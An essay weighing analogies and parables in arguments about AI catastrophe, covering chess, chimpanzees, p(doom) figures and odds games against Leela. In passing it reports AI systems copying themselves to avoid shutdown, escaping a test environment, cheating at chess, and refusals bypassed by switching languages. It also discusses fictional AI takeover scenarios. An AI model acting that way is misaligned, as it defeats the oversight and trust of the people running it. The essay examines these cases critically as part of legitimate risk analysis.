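# Analogies and historical precedents in arguments about the probability of AI catastrophe

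## What is an argument by analogy, and what is it used for in the debate about AI catastrophe?

An argument by analogy takes a conclusion about a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, and applies it to a less familiar one, the target. In the debate about AI catastrophe, the target is AI. An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence kills most or all people, or permanently takes control of the future away from them. Nothing of the kind has happened, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases, and people argue at least partly by analogy instead. Those who are worried point to chess programs that no human can beat, the fate of chimpanzees in a world run by humans, or the European conquest of the Americas. Those who are less worried point to failed prophecies of doom or to technologies that people learned to manage.

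### The case for catastrophe in four steps

Versions of the case for expecting a catastrophe differ in detail, but most of them need four things to be true:

1. Developers build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task.
2. This AI pursues goals that conflict with human goals. The usual word for a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want is misalignment.
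3. The AI is able to overpower humanity.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

The best-known statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was the first organisation devoted to AI safety, and Soares is its president. The title states their thesis, and they mean it literally. The first part argues that superintelligence would be lethal, the second tells a fictional story of how that might happen, and the third argues that people should stop AI development. The book makes comparisons throughout, using parables about gods and chatbots as well as examples from human evolution and chess.

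In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger seriously, summarizes the basic case in three claims. He says that nobody really understands how to give an AI specific goals, that AI is getting smarter quickly and may overtake us, and that AI may eventually replace us because human intelligence let us replace chimps and other animals. In this short version, the analogy with chimps and other animals is the only support for the third claim.

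In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee identifies three claims in the case for doom: that humans are on a path to superhuman AI, that such systems will gain great power over the physical world, and that we don't know how to make them use it well. He agrees that engineers cannot build AI models that predictably follow instructions. He disputes the claim about power with historical comparisons, pointing out that the physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park helped win a war but none of them ended up ruling anyone.

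Each of the familiar comparisons belongs mainly to one step. For the first, people cite railways and other technology booms to argue about how fast AI will advance and how much of the current investment will pay off. Human evolution supports the second step, because natural selection favoured whatever spread genes but produced humans, who use contraception. Chess, the chimpanzees and the conquest of the Americas belong to the third. People cite nuclear weapons and the mixed record of past warnings for the fourth.

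Textbooks on reasoning commonly advise that several analogies for the same conclusion make an argument stronger, but the analogies here mostly support different conclusions. Someone who finds the evolution comparison convincing has a reason to expect misaligned AI, but not to think that it would win a fight. Since all four steps of the argument have to hold, a strong step can't make up for a weak one.

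### How an analogy carries a conclusion

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. An atom looks nothing like a solar system, but in the old textbook picture, electrons circle a nucleus as planets circle the sun. An analogy between AI and apes therefore depends on whether the same relations hold in both cases, not on whether computers resemble apes.

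An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things, a source and a target, and concludes that the target shares some further feature of the source, or has a similar one. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and sometimes it does not follow at all. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from 1785. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does, and that several of them have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too might have living things on them.

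Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote an influential account of analogy in 1966, would set out such an argument as a table with one column for the Earth and one for, say, Mars. The rows list similarities, such as that both planets orbit the sun and rotate. Each column shows how the features of one planet are connected, such as which features of the Earth allow life. Reid had many similarities but did not explain the connections, such as how having a moon or turning on an axis helps to produce life.

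Hesse set three conditions for accepting an argument by analogy in science. The two cases must resemble each other in observable ways. The connections within the source must be causal, with no strong reason to deny that the same sort of cause could work in the target. And nobody may have shown that the target lacks something essential to the way the source works. For example, physicists once based their theory of heat on an analogy with flowing fluid, which Hesse considered unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. A difference that bears on the conclusion in this way is a disanalogy. Many differences, such as the difference in colour between the Earth and Mars, do not bear on the conclusion.

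Bartha thinks that Hesse was on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. He was right, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction. Bartha therefore replaced Hesse's rules with two conditions. First, there must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over, which he calls the prior association. Second, there must be what he calls the potential for generalization, meaning that there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target and no critical disanalogy rules it out. Bartha (2009) defends the idea at book length in *By Parallel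 Reasoning*.

The connection can be a statistical pattern or even a mathematical proof, but in the AI debate it is nearly always a cause. This report calls that cause the mechanism, meaning whatever produced the outcome in the source and would also have to operate in the target.

Asking about mechanism first also guards against the mistake of assuming that more similarities always make an analogy stronger. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is very cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold is bad for life, so the argument is weaker for present-day Mars than for ancient Mars, despite the closer resemblance.

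In the chimpanzee analogy, humans are cleverer than chimps and dominate them, so a superintelligence cleverer than humans would dominate humans. To meet Bartha's first condition, someone making this argument has to explain what it was about human intelligence that produced the domination. To meet his second, they have to show that the same thing could work for a computer program whose hardware belongs to somebody else. Lee argues in Understanding AI that a rogue AI would start with a massive material disadvantage against governments and large companies, which may be a critical disanalogy. Whether he is right is a question about power and resources, and finding more similarities between chimps and people would not settle it.

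### Three jobs for an analogy

People put analogies to quite different uses, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from taking one use for another.

Some analogies only explain a claim. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a news report on a public row over the risk, makes a comparison with flying, in which Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This conveys how large ten per cent is when lives depend on it. The comparison assumes the ten per cent figure, so it gives readers who doubt the figure no reason to doubt it less.

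An analogy can also show that something is possible, and a single real case, known as an existence proof, is enough. Alexander mentions people who cite a mathematical result as showing that true intelligence is impossible, but who cannot explain why the result doesn't rule out human beings. Humans are a sufficient counterexample. Human evolution likewise answers anyone who claims that a process selecting for one thing could never produce a mind that wants another. But such arguments depend on how the case is described. A cleverer group has certainly displaced a less clever one. To conclude from this that AI could displace us, we would have to show that AI fits the same description for the same reasons, which is again the question about mechanism.

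The remaining use of an analogy is to suggest how often something happens, which requires much more than the other uses do. It requires a reference class, meaning a set of past cases to which the new one belongs, and a base rate, meaning the share of those cases that turned out badly. The set must include cases where nothing happened. Alexander complains of people who treat one failed prediction as proof that predictions always fail. He also gives an example for each side. Alarm about overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the disaster did not come. In early 2020, while Covid was still confined to China, the media kept reassuring the public, and the disaster did come. These two episodes show that both alarm and calm can be wrong, but not how often either is.

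Only this last use bears directly on probability. An existence proof can persuade someone who had put the chance of a catastrophe at zero to raise it, but it doesn't show whether to raise it to one per cent or to fifty. Bartha makes a similar distinction in the encyclopedia. Calling an idea plausible may mean that it has a certain probability, or only that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation, and he warns that it is hard to translate one meaning into the other. The same distinction separates Reid's readers. The logician Susan Stebbing thought his argument "not unplausible", because Reid concluded so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it, on the ground that we know too little about what else might matter.

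In most of science the weaker meaning is enough, because a test comes next. "Let the experiment be made," Franklin wrote at the end of his list. When the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed in 1934 that a new compound made mice curl their tails just as morphine did, he guessed that it might also dull pain, and trials on animals and then people showed that it did. His analogy only had to justify the trials. Researchers can test parts of the argument for AI catastrophe on the systems they have, but nobody can test the catastrophe itself and learn from the result. The argument therefore relies on analogies for support that Franklin could get from an experiment.

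### The probabilities people have stated

People in the debate call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe their "p(doom)". Five sets of figures from 2025 and 2026 come up repeatedly below.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave his figure in September 2026 while endorsing a colleague's resignation post. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him at length. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a single number on stage in Washington, which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. He gave a range in a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Will MacAskill, a philosopher and critic of Yudkowsky and Soares, restated his view in an exchange about their book. Alexander's figures come from his review.

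| Who | When | Probability | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Dario Amodei | 17 September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date given |
| Dario Amodei | 17 June 2026 | 10–25% | collapse of civilisation | no date reported |
| Will MacAskill | late 2025 | 1–10% | existential catastrophe from AI | no date given |
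| Scott Alexander | September 2025 | under 25% | "p(doom)", not further defined | no date given |
| Scott Alexander | September 2025 | at least 5–10% | the "full nightmare scenario" | within the next decade |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | no figure; near certainty | everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence | no date given |

The entries in the third column are answers to different questions, so they don't rank these people by pessimism. Hubinger's is the most exact, because it specifies an outcome and a deadline. He added that he considers the risk from present models low, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Amodei's interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and gave a less specific answer. Lee notes that "the autonomous danger of the model"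 was among the risks Amodei had in mind, so his 25% may well include disasters that people cause using AI. His estimate for extinction alone could therefore be lower than Hubinger's.

MacAskill said that his range depends on how the risk is defined. He also described a broader position, shared with several more pessimistic colleagues, that the chance of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%. Alexander's second figure is a lower bound, since he thinks that a sceptic who multiplies out all the uncertain steps will struggle to get the ten-year risk any lower.

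Yudkowsky and Soares claim only to know what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so a reader can accept their claim entirely and still think that nobody will build superintelligence for a century. Alexander finds their institute "kind of cagey" about its overall probability of catastrophe and guesses that the figure is 95 to 99%.

Other well-known estimates differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10 to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, regards any number as a wild guess and said instead that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which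 the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. When the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10%, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. According to Axios, when people inside an AI company give a figure like 10%, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

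## What can a parable show about AI?

A parable is an argument by analogy with an invented source. When the source is historical, a critic can check whether the supposed cause produced the outcome, but in a parable the author decides what causes what. Every parable therefore meets Bartha's first condition, a clear connection within the source. The story doesn't help establish whether the same connection holds for AI. For each parable, it is useful to separate the claim it is meant to illustrate from the premise it assumes without argument.

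### Wishes that come true

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was already using fairy tales in this way in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and nearly drowns before the master comes back. Wiener argued that people who use a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The fable assumes, without argument, that magic takes orders literally. Wiener pointed this out himself, and said that many other tales share the assumption, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

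His argument would hold without the fairy tale of the broom. He argued that people steer by feedback, so being able to switch a machine off is useless if they find out too late that they should. He compared such people to a patient whose muscles work perfectly but who falls over because his limbs send no information about their position. He also cited a real machine, a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training.

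Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, prefers the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial intelligence King Midas problem*, he describes a robot that destroys mankind by brilliantly pursuing the wrong objective. The Midas story assumes, without argument, a god who grants the wish immediately, literally and permanently. Russell wants to remove that premise by building machines that start out unsure of what people want and learn it by watching and interacting with them. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argues that this uncertainty would make the machines easier to control and more deferential.

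Both original tales include a rescue. The sorcerer comes home, and in Ovid's version of Midas the god lets the king wash off the gift in a river. People who apply the tales to AI usually leave out the rescuer, although the fourth step in the case for catastrophe concerns whether anyone could carry out such a rescue.

The best-known modern parable is the paperclip maker. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly build a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom claims that a goal that leaves people out can cause a disaster without any malice. His story assumes a goal that is never satisfied and a machine strong enough to rebuild the planet, without arguing for them. Wiener had a smaller-scale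 version, in which a bottle factory runs at maximum productivity until its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles. The mistake is the same in both stories, but Bostrom's ends with the end of the world rather than bankruptcy because he gave his machine far more power.

People disagree about what the paperclip story illustrates. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Paperclip maximizer*, many readers thought it was about an AI that faithfully follows a badly chosen instruction, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky has said that he meant it to illustrate an inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to humans. Choosing instructions more carefully would prevent an outer failure but not an inner one.

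In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guard against a misreading of their parable by giving several versions of it. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, a company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a toy example, Mink becomes superintelligent, cages people and forces them to chat happily all day. With one minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone. With a modest complication, it wants strings of nonsense such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp", which set off its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does. With a big complication, it prefers its partners angry.

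Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a company can't infer an AI's preferences from the target it trained the AI on. Their evidence is human evolution, and the Mink parable adds none. Mink's tastes change from version to version, but every version begins after it has become superintelligent and can arrange the world as it likes. Someone could therefore accept everything about Mink's tastes and still have no reason to expect an AI to gain that power.

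### The sparrows and the owl

Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl, which could help them build nests and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One sparrow asks whether they should first work out how to tame it. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look. The few who stay behind soon find it difficult to study owl-taming without an owl, and Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends.

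He claims that people should learn to control a powerful thing before they acquire it. He doesn't have to argue that the owl hatchling would be dangerous, because readers already know that owls eat small birds. But why AI would be dangerous is a large part of the dispute. A similar story about people raising a wolf cub might end well, since people domesticated wolves into dogs.

The sparrows also have no weak owls to practise on, whereas AI developers have many weaker systems. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 Asterisk review of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, Clara Collier reports that most people working on the problem expect future AI to resemble present systems closely enough for work on present systems to be useful. In her reading, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a break after which most lessons from present systems no longer apply. Bostrom's fable fits their view because it includes such a break.

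### The hominid-god's game

Another of the book's parables answers the objection that thinking alone can't give anyone power over the physical world. Two million years ago, gods are playing a game for dominion over the Earth, each with its own family of living things. The hominid-god announces that it has nearly won. The scorpion-god objects that these apes have no armour, claws or poison, and the whale-god that they don't even have the largest brains. The redwood-god says that nobody can think their way into orbit, and it can't see where in the apes' metabolism the rocket fuel will come from. A bacteria-god, after billions of years of play, remarks that brains have not been much of an advantage so far. The hominid-god stands by its claim, and the apes' descendants did eventually reach orbit.

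Without the gods, the argument runs like this:

1. The redwood-god assumes that a creature can do only what its body can do.
2. Humans reached the Moon, and their bodies produce no rocket fuel.
3. The assumption is therefore false, because a mind can work through tools, materials and other creatures.
4. An AI, too, could work through things outside itself.
5. So the lack of a suitable body does not, on its own, rule out power over the physical world.

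This argument is sound and depends on a real fact. It is an existence proof, in the sense used in the previous section, and it refutes the claim that a program must be harmless because it is only a program.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the winner of their parable already knowing the outcome, so it does not show how often a clever newcomer wins. They gave the boast about brains to the one god whose boast came true. The gods of elephants, dolphins and crows, or a god who sponsored only the Neanderthals, could have made the same boast and been wrong. Also, only a species that won in this way is around to write parables about it. The story would read the same whether intelligence nearly always led to dominion or humans were a freak result.

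The bacteria-god deserves more credit than it gets, because its rule had held for billions of years before it failed. The parable shows that such a rule can fail, but a single example, chosen because the rule failed, can't show how far to trust the rule next time.

The redwood-god was also partly right, since rockets took hands, mines, factories and a very long series of experiments as well as thought. Collier makes this point in the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), in which Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replies to her review. She doubts that raw intelligence is the main obstacle to taking over the world. The biologists she has asked are extremely sceptical that the bioengineering in the institute's stories would work without many slow rounds of real experiments.

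A commenter on *That Alien Message The Animation* makes a similar complaint about an older AI parable, in which humans stand in for the AI and have thousands of years to outthink their captors. The commenter says those humans have a whole universe's worth of computing power, while an AI has only the little that people give it.

### Why tell parables at all

Wiener had a practical reason for using a parable. Much of his audience believed that a machine could produce only what people had put into it, and concluded that machines would always stay under control. Someone who holds that view will not sit through an argument about feedback and time scales, but can see at once that a broom told to fetch water might obey and still flood the house. Wiener ended by urging scientists to use "the full strength of our imagination" to examine where their new powers might lead.

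*Analogy bank for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends analogies on similar grounds. Some optimists don't accept that a technology can do more harm than good, and cigarettes give them an example. People can then discuss whether AI belongs in the same category. The post also warns that audiences can mistake such an illustration for a reason the conclusion depends on.

People do sometimes fail to imagine how events will unfold. Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that around 2005 people insisted nobody would be stupid enough to let an AI use the internet or go near a factory. Worried people answered with elaborate stories about how an AI might hack its way out. Companies then chose to connect their AI systems to the internet. The sceptics were wrong, and the worried people predicted the result correctly but imagined a more complicated route to it than was needed.

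### Invented details, opposite tales and bad history

Much of the book's second part follows an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, observes that Sable gets past obstacle after obstacle, and that nothing guarantees a real AI the same luck. People could also strengthen each obstacle, for example by guarding a model's files or a biology laboratory more closely. Alexander objects to an invented technique in the story that makes Sable suddenly much smarter, and asks why it is there if not to "rig the game". Harms replies that the argument doesn't depend on the technique. He says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until it had won, to show that their case doesn't require an AI to improve itself much.

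But if the details don't matter to the argument, they can't support it either. In the story, Sable's makers contain earlier models with "clever tricks" that fail once an AI thinks deeply enough. "This is a parable, not an argument," Collier wrote. In her view, the story reaches its outcome just by calling the safeguards shallow and the AI's abilities deep.

Another commenter answered her with a passage from the book containing an invented case and a real one. The invented case is an alarm that catches thoughts about gods throwing lightning but misses the same thoughts when they are put in terms of electricity. In the real one, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get round the refusals more easily by asking in Portuguese. Only the Portuguese case is evidence. Collier responded that supervision has also worked in many cases.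 The two were now arguing about how often safeguards fail, a question real cases can help to answer.

A true story can lose its value as evidence if the teller leaves out an important detail. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) examines Geoffrey Hinton's anecdote about a chatbot that copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Apollo Research's transcripts of the test show that a human had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy and to achieve its goal at all costs, because nothing else mattered. With that instruction restored, the anecdote is much closer to the story of the sorcerer's broom, which kept carrying out its order, than to one about an AI that wants to live. That may be worrying too, but for a different reason.

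Stories with the opposite moral are also easy to tell. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, describes England in 1009, when King Æthelred responded to a Viking army with three days of national prayer. By 1014 the king had fled to Normandy and the Archbishop of York was preaching that the world was nearing its end. The world didn't end, and Robbins wants readers to be equally unimpressed by talk of an AI apocalypse. But an alarmist could use the same events. The Vikings were real and burned Oxford, and by Robbins' own account, part of the fleet the king had built to defend England went rogue and raided the English coast. The events don't show which moral applies to AI.

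A historical comparison can get the history wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people with hopeful plans for making superintelligence safe sound like alchemists proclaiming grand principles for turning lead into gold. Collier replies in a footnote that real alchemical texts are "painfully specific and process oriented", and that Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy much as he wrote about physics. Harms thinks the comparison is about the alchemists' hubris, which came from knowing particular processes but not the general principles behind them. Collier answers that alchemists pursued general principles too and, as far as she knows, were no more arrogant than other scholars of their time.

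She is more convincing about how alchemists wrote and thought. A weaker version of the comparison still holds, because the alchemists never turned lead into gold despite careful work and good notes, and they lacked the theory to understand why. Their example shows that diligence without theory can fail, but not that it usually does, since brewers made good beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was.

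### Do old stories decide the debate in advance?

The science writer Philip Ball's objection in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) is broader than any single parable. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of debate by drawing on a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines, so the public was ready to believe in an AI apocalypse before anyone examined the evidence. He says the real answer to people like Hubinger concerns the framing, not the numbers. In a companion piece, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that such people are sincere but complains that nobody asks how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10%.

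The psychologist Steven Pinker had earlier listed the Sorcerer's Apprentice, Faust and Frankenstein alongside the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug as products of the same appetite for dark technological fantasies. An essay for the Social Science Research Council goes further and concludes that AI warnings should matter less to policymakers because the warnings resemble older prophecies of the apocalypse.

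That conclusion doesn't follow, because where an idea comes from does not settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914, but anyone who dismissed the bomb as science fiction in 1940 would have been wrong. Ball's point supports a more modest conclusion. If people grew up on stories about murderous machines, the fact that many of them find the danger believable is weaker evidence that it is real. This doesn't affect other arguments for the danger.

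Ball also worries that talk of extinction obscures present harms such as fraud and deepfakes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue*, similarly want to shift attention from the worst possible outcome to how societies build AI into their institutions. This may be good advice about priorities, but as Alexander points out, showing that one thing is dangerous doesn't show that another is safe.

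Ball is most persuasive about a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a test environment that was meant to be sealed and accessed the data platform Hugging Face. Many reports said that the model had "gone rogue". Ball thinks this wording turned a company's mistake into a story about a wayward machine. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. But that condition is what worried Wiener in 1960, when he warned that people might not know they should turn a machine off until it was too late.

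## Does computer chess show that a smarter machine would defeat humanity?

People who expect an AI to overpower humanity are often asked, reasonably, how it would do so. Many answer with an analogy to chess. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and an amateur playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without knowing how it will happen.

### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

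In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is still a claim about the world, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

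A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay finds nothing strange in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can't say when the heating will come on, but can say how warm the room will be. Such predictions require knowing the goal and having evidence that the person or device can reach it. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of the game only because he knows that Kasparov wants to win. The commenter points to Kasparov's record against ordinary masters as evidence that he can.

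*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which plan or technology an AI would use against humanity, only that humanity would lose. They also argue that nobody can know in advance what a superintelligence would want, so the chess analogy supports only the claim that it would get what it wants. The claim that this would be bad for people depends on the argument about misalignment. The second condition is also a problem, because no AI has a record of beating humanity.

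In chess, the record comes as a number. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and the difference between two ratings predicts the weaker player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 24%, and a player rated 400 points below has one of about 9%. With a gap of 800 points, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%, which could mean two draws and no wins in a hundred games. According to TechSpot, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, or engines, has a rating of around 3,653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest. Engines earn their ratings mostly by playing each other, so the comparison with human ratings is rough, but Stockfish would undoubtedly beat Carlsen.

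A rating is also a simplification. apriiori (2025), in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, quotes a short story in which a character describes a rating gap as many small differences in skill, most of which favor the same player when averaged over the positions the two players are likely to reach. In some positions the stronger player may be worse. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game in which Stockfish's evaluation showed an almost certain win against another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a defensive formation the attacker can't break into, and drew. Humans can easily see why the fortress holds. Such blind spots have not helped people beat Stockfish in ordinary games, and *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* concludes that an AI wouldn't have to be better than us at every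 task to defeat us.

So the argument is sound within chess. But the ratings measure play from the normal starting position under the normal rules, and a conflict between people and an AI would have neither.

### Hidden information and open-ended rules

In Understanding AI, Lee calls chess a poor model of the world because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. Generals, by contrast, have to act without knowing much of what matters, and battles rarely go as planned. Like Collier, Lee thinks progress often depends more on slow experiments than on brainpower.

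Hidden information alone would not protect people from a more skilled machine. In 2017 a computer program beat leading professionals at a form of poker in which players cannot see each other's cards. Luck protects the weaker side to some extent, since a poor player can win one hand against an expert, though not finish ahead over a thousand hands. If an AI had only one chance to seize power, and much depended on luck, even a huge advantage in skill would not make its victory as certain as it would be in chess.

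The world's complexity may also favour the more intelligent side. A child who has learned the trick can draw with anybody at noughts and crosses because there are so few possible moves. Chess has more possible moves and rewards skill far more, and the real world offers more options still. A clever schemer could use secrets and new technology or turn an enemy's allies, none of which a chess player can do.

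An AI might not follow the rules. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports on a study in which AI models played against Stockfish. Some cheated, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which got help from Stockfish itself. People don't have to follow the rules either, and someone who is losing to a chess engine can stop the game.

Having more moves helps only a player who can tell good ones from bad. Leela learned chess by playing an enormous number of games against itself, each with a definite result. One of Lee's readers points out that in chess the rules are known in advance, the game has a clear end and it is fairly easy to see who is ahead, none of which is true of biology. An AI couldn't rehearse a world takeover millions of times, except in a simulation that might be inaccurate.

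Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, also emphasise how hard the future is to predict, and they doubt that an AI could take over by playing what they call "3-dimensional chess". Another of Lee's readers replies that a system can be hard to predict but easy to steer, because a small push can have a large effect. That is true of some unstable systems, but steering one means repeatedly measuring it and correcting its course, so an AI would need sensors and influence in the right places as well as intelligence.

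### Chess with missing pieces

Lee's objection that a rogue AI would start with few resources is easier to test. Chess players normally start with equal material, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. Players have long made mismatched games fair by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Odds games are the closest available measure of how much skill can make up for a lack of resources.

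In 2023 the blogger titotal played the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed, and described the results in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. His rating was about 1,100, against an estimated 3,549 for the version of Stockfish he used, which gave him a theoretical chance of about one in 1.3 million in a normal game. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without its bishops. When it started without one rook, he lost about 20 games before he managed a draw, and he needed some 30 more to win one. He lost every game when it was missing only a knight.

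Against the queenless engine, he played safely and swapped pieces whenever he could. By the usual values, he began with 39 points of material against 30. Once all the knights and bishops were traded, he would have 27 against 18, so his nine-point lead would grow from 30% more material than the engine had to 50% more, and the engine would have fewer pieces left to trick him with. He concluded that there is always some level of material advantage that intelligence can't overcome. Another writer had reached a similar conclusion without playing the games. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that losing a queen would cut the engine AlphaZero's rating from about 3,500 to about 1,500, so a grandmaster should reliably crush it.

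But Stockfish is a poor test of what a machine can do without a queen. It chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, and a player without a queen always loses to perfect replies. A player who expects human mistakes would set traps and avoid swapping pieces. The volunteers behind Leela built engines that do this. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained Leela further on games played without a knight, against a program that imitated strong human players.

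The special training had a large effect. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches at knight odds against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In March 2024, David Navara comfortably beat a version without the training. Nine months later, the specially trained version beat Awonder Liang. In the fastest part of each match (three minutes per player plus two seconds a move), Navara won four games and lost one, while Liang won none and lost six.

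Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds engines, reported many of the later results. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reproduces his accounts of Benjamin's match, a set of games by Fabiano Caruana, and one-minute games at queen odds. Kaufman described Hikaru Nakamura's games in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The other figures below come from the Navara and Liang comparison and from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In the time column, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

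| When | Human side | Leela starts without | Time for the human | Human wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara, grandmaster | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 4–1–1 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0–4–6 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster, rated 2,473 | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 2–5–1 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0–1–8 |
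| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura, world number two | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 1–2–13 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 2–5–7 |
| November 2025 | club players and masters, average 2,166 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 5–8–18 |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | players rated over 3,000 online for one-minute games | queen | 1 min | 58–50–338 |

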